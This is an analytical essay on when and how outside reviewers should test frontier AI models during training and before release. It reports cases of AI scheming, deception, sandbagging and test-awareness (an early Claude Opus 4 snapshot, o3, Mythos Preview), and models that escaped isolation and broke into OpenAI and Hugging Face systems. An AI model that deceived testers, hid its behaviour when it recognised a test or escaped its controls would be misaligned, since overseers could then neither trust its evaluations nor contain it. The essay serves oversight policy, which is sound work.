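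Reviewers can check some of these answers against each other. A model's abilities tend to rise fairly predictably with computing power and data, so a developer that plans a record training run but expects only a small improvement should have to explain why.

Reviewers can also examine the threat models, which describe how a person could use the AI model to cause serious harm, or how the model could cause it without human direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert advice and experience with released models among the sources for its risk assessments, and most of this material exists before training starts.

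Developers have to settle security early because a thief could steal a model long before its release. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. An outside reviewer who found a weakness at this stage would therefore raise it while the developer might still delay training.

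Once training is under way, reviewers can test checkpoints, but the results are hard to interpret. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that testing a model during training still presents technical problems. An early version may do badly on a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. Some developers run quick automated tests throughout training and investigate if the scores jump. An unexpectedly low score can also deserve attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

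For outside reviewers, a checkpoint may be most useful for getting their tests to work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the software to run them or repeat the ones that failed. Apollo Research gave up on a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for much the same reason. With an earlier checkpoint, it could have developed its experiments sooner, even if it had to discard the first results.

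During training, reviewers and developers can also agree on which claims the safety case will make and what evidence would support or defeat each one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company describes full safety cases as a long-term aim. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

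No known standard sorts these subjects by how long an early finding should last. The following table is an original attempt.

| What reviewers examine | When they can start | Should an early finding last? | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Before training | Yes, often for several models | An unexpected ability, or new evidence about attackers |
| Security | Before training | Yes, while the arrangements stay the same | A breach, a move to another data centre, or a model that attracts stronger attackers |
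| Expected abilities | Before training | No, they are only forecasts | The first test results |
| Test methods | Before training, with trial runs on checkpoints | Mostly | A model that recognises the tests or gets nearly everything right |
| Structure of the safety case | During training | Mostly | A new kind of risk |
| Evidence that the model has a dangerous ability | During training | Usually | Strong evidence that the ability has gone |
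| Evidence that it lacks one | During training | No | Further training or better tools |
| Honesty and other behaviour | During training | No | Further training |
| Filters and other safeguards | During training, if earlier models already use them | Partly | A change to the safeguard or to the model's abilities |
| The model, tools and safeguards together | On the final version | Not applicable | Any significant change after release |

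A finding that a checkpoint can do something dangerous should hold up better in later versions than a finding that it can't, since further training usually adds abilities. For example, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The early result gave the company time to work on those safeguards. If the first tests had found nothing, OpenAI would have learned much less, because it would still have had to test the later version.

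### Duties to give early notice

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has reached the threshold if its training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends, and sometimes before it begins.

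Under the rule, the Commission learns that a powerful model is coming, but outside reviewers don't get a checkpoint to test. Belfield points out that the Act also requires technical documents containing much of the information on his list, but reviewers can't see from a document how a model behaves.

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report planned and ongoing training of models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. They also had to report how they protected these models and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make these reports quarterly and have them cover plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Trump's Executive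 Order 14409 of June 2026 lets developers ask about a model under development but does not require them to.

California has a narrower duty. Its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries can therefore cover unreleased models.

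Early notice is useful even if it only lets reviewers plan their work, as Michael Dudek of the NRC argued for reactors. Belfield makes the same argument for government AI institutes and thinks knowing when training will end could speed up their evaluations.

### How far checkpoints differ from released models

Tests before release usually examine a development checkpoint, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The outside reviewers mentioned in a system card have therefore usually tested an earlier version of the product, though readers may assume they tested the one on sale.

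In February 2025, METR spent a week testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI had provided. METR found that the checkpoint's ability to work without human help fell between that of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which agreed with OpenAI's own results. This is a fairly harmless example of testing a version that later changed. The changes may have made little difference to that ability, but METR's tests could not show whether they affected anything else.

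One checkpoint can also be stronger than another in some areas and weaker in others. When Anthropic tested several versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, some did better on questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others did better at hacking or working autonomously. A reviewer who had seen only one version could have underestimated a later one in one field and overestimated it in another.

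The best-documented difference concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo Research found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against using the model, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic's system card describes the snapshot's attempts to write computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. These attempts would probably not have worked, but Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic blamed the problem largely on the snapshot's readiness to obey extreme instructions from whoever set it up, and said it had mostly corrected this before release.

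Apollo's advice was sound for the snapshot but was out of date for the released model. Somebody had to test the behaviour again, so d in the model given earlier was close to one for this kind of finding. But the early test gave Anthropic outside confirmation of a serious fault while the company could still fix it, which is the kind of benefit developers in other industries hope to get from advice.

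It also showed later reviewers where to look. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that safety training can stop a model from acting on a bad goal without removing the goal. If so, when an early version has a fault, reviewers should test the corrected version harder, since the model may only have learned to hide the fault.

In the 2026 cases, reviewers were still testing models that changed during the review. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days of testing, and Apollo received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers who receive a second version must decide, with very little time left, which tests to repeat.

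A longer access window can make this worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day review, leaving the tested version too different from the released one. The developer can leave the model unchanged during the review, which may delay its release, or keep improving it and accept that reviewers will have to repeat some tests.

No known study compares results from the same full set of outside tests on a checkpoint and on the released model. Developers could fill much of this gap with little effort by running the reviewers' automated tests on both versions and publishing the differences. After a few releases, reviewers could use those differences to estimate how much work they need to repeat for each kind of finding.

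### Which late changes alter risk most?

Training that lets a model work alone for longer is probably among the more dangerous late changes, though no ranking of them has been published. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that some OpenAI staff had begun to use. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also made it more likely to do things nobody wanted. Staff found failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

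Repeating the original tests would not have helped, because they had missed the failures the first time. When a late change gives a model a new way of working, reviewers need to add new tests as well as rerun the old ones.

Better tools can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with better ones later. A record of what reviewers examined should therefore list the tools, instructions and surrounding software as well as the model version.

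Changes to safeguards can matter just as much. A reviewer who finds that Fable 5.2 refuses to help a hacker learns little about Mythos 5.2, its twin with looser safeguards. Wider release also changes the risk, because a filter adequate for a few trusted companies may fail once many thousands of people try to get around it.

Safety training is the hardest late change to judge. It should make the model behave better, but it may also change how the model behaves when its reasoning suggests it is being tested. To measure how much such reasoning affects behaviour, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages that suggested a test raised the rate of covert actions, such as withholding information, from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A later checkpoint could therefore appear better behaved partly because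 it is better at recognising tests.

Changes to tone, layout or speed should matter much less, though developers or reviewers should still confirm this with quick automated tests. They could agree beforehand which changes would trigger a fuller review, as the cases of altered aircraft and reactors suggested. Good triggers include a new tool, a longer period of unsupervised work, a looser filter, or a score well above the last reviewed version's.

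### How many days would early review save?

Suppose a full review takes one team 20 business days, the EU figure, and the team can do 60 per cent of the work before it gets the final version but must later repeat a quarter of that early work. Both shares are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements of either. The next table shows one way of dividing the work that would produce these shares.

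| Work | Days in a full review | Done early | Repeated later | Left after the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models, test design and set-up | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Final behaviour and safeguards | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

The formula from the earlier model gives the same result:

20 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 11 days

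Early review cuts the wait from 20 business days to 11 but increases the team's total work from 20 days to 23, not counting extra meetings.

A review might not delay a release at all if the developer needs two or three weeks to prepare the launch anyway and leaves the model unchanged during that time, since reviewers can finish in those weeks. If the developer wants to keep training until the day before release, the review either delays the release or covers an older version of the model.

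Eleven days is still more than several reviewers got in 2025 and 2026. To fit the work into five days with a quarter of the early work repeated, the team would have to do all of it early:

20 × (1 − s + 0.25s) = 5, so s = 1

That isn't possible, because nobody can test the final behaviour and safeguards before they exist. Even if the team never had to repeat anything, the eight days of final work in the example would remain.

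A developer that allows only five days must therefore accept a narrower final review or pay for more reviewers. Twice as many reviewers might finish the 11 days of work in about six if they could divide it evenly, but some tests depend on the results of others, and few people have the necessary skills.

This estimate depends heavily on how much of the work reviewers do early. They would have 14 days left if they did only 40 per cent early, and eight if they did 80 per cent. Reusable tests and safeguards shared with earlier models would help most, because reviewers could settle more before the final version arrives.

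### Risks that begin before release

A checkpoint can do harm as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a reactor design can't hurt anyone until the plant is built and running. OpenAI learned this during internal tests of its models' hacking ability, for which it had reduced their safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had not been told to target Hugging Face.

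A review timed only for public release would come too late for some risks. The Frontier Model Forum separates risks by when they can begin. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes serious only after a wide release, so developers can deal with it later. But a model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or would be valuable to a hostile government can be dangerous during training.

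OpenAI now divides its precautions into three stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes them:

| Stage | Main precaution |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated environment |
| Use by staff | Test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely |
| Release outside the company | Protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

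The review before staff use would be a good time for outsiders to examine a checkpoint, because the model can already do useful work by then and the developer has to prepare evidence for its own decision anyway. They could look at the same evidence and raise objections before thousands of employees start to rely on the model. They would have to review the model again before release, because staff use may reveal new failures, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

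OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to a quotation in Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate structure. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review. Outside testers have no comparable power. They would have more influence if such a committee had to answer their objections in writing.

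### Amodei's waiting period

Another way to give reviewers time is to restrict what a developer does with a finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a US law, including risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

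Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's promise is much weaker than what its chief executive proposes for everyone. Reuters noted this gap in a passage relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

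| Wait | Approximate business days |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 |
| Proposed minimum of 60 days | 43 |
| Proposed maximum of 90 days | 64 |

The review in the example would take one business day longer than Anthropic's wait if reviewers did 60 per cent of the work early, and twice as long as the wait if they did none. Under the proposed law, reviewers could complete the whole 20-day review after training and still leave the developer weeks to fix what they found, so they would need early checkpoints much less.

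But the wait covers only research on future models, so a company could sell the model to the public on the fifth day and still obey the rule. Reviewers would also need access during the wait, which is why the proposal for evaluators inside companies matters. They could then find a serious fault before the model influenced its successor, even if customers were already using the model.

Critics disagree about whether such a wait is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop the race towards self-improving AI altogether. He asks readers to imagine six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

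Amodei considers a general pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. The essay also calls Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a 60 to 90 day wait would be hard for one company to adopt alone, so it makes more sense as a law that also binds competitors. The length of the wait matters less to reviewers than whether the developer must address their findings before it ends. Without that requirement, a model that failed its tests on the tenth day could start work on its successor five days later.

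### Leaks, delays and deeper access

Developers have good reason to be wary of early review, because a training plan can reveal a release date, a budget and the expected quality of the product months before competitors would otherwise learn of them. Belfield accepts that companies may want to keep such details from the public, but argues that preparing the information would add little work because companies need most of it themselves. Belfield suggests publishing the less sensitive parts and giving the rest to trusted bodies such as the home government.

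An unfinished model is even more sensitive to share because it may lack its final safeguards, so a thief or a dishonest tester could do more with it. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, identify seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Charnock and colleagues add that reviewers who work for several companies might unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Longer reviews also take up the developer's staff time and may interfere with its release schedule.

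Evaluators reply that limited access makes their findings unreliable. Apollo Research wants at least the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further for testing. It also wants outside testers to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but it has evidence that outward behaviour can mislead. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of a model called Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 6.5 per cent of cases, although the model said so in only 0.8 per cent.

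Early access and deep access can partly replace each other. A reviewer who can study a final model's internal activity may learn things in a week that a month of questioning the model would not reveal. But the reviewer must already know the methods, so some practice on checkpoints would still help.

Reviewers can do much of this work without removing the model from the developer's computers. They can run approved tests there, using accounts that expire automatically and log everything they open. Developers can keep particularly sensitive documents in a reading room. These measures take time to set up, which is another reason to arrange them during training instead of in the last week before release.

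The most extensive form of early review would give evaluators the same access as employees, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators this way. They could follow a model from plan to release and would hear about late changes without waiting for a formal notice. They could also become too close to the people whose work they judge, as FDA staff did with Biogen. The EMA addresses this risk by using different people for advice and evaluation, which would suit AI as well. An embedded evaluator could pass the evidence to a final reviewer who had not helped shape the model.

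### When a new model appears every few weeks

Early review saves the developer time by giving reviewers more work, and reviewers may already have too much. Anthropic's three releases between 1 September and 9 November 2026 came about 25 business days apart on average. The review in the example takes a team 23 days, so one team could barely keep up with Anthropic's releases and would have no time for OpenAI's or Google's.

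Reviewers therefore can't give every model a full review. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually skip the detailed assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. For a small improvement, automated comparisons with an earlier model are often enough and take days, while deeper tests of a model near a risk threshold can take up to a couple of weeks. The depth of access could vary in the same way. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and access to a model's inner workings for large jumps in ability.

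Some expensive studies don't have to be timed to model releases. To test whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, researchers may have to train and supervise many volunteers with and without access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum thinks such studies may work better as periodic checks on the general level of risk than as tests of each release. Developers can also reuse threat models and test methods across several models, much as different reactor applications can cite one topical report.

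Reviewers should test checkpoints after important events, such as a jump in test scores, the start of staff use or a new tool, rather than on fixed dates. FDA staff and drug companies preferred meetings triggered by events because fixed schedules kept slipping, and AI training is at least as hard to predict.

Under this system, developers decide which models count as small improvements. They may be wrong, and they have a reason to be optimistic. As with reactors and aircraft, reviewers should compare each model with the last one that got a full review, not just with its predecessor. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that track test scores during training. If reviewers could see those scores, they could choose for themselves which models to spend time on.
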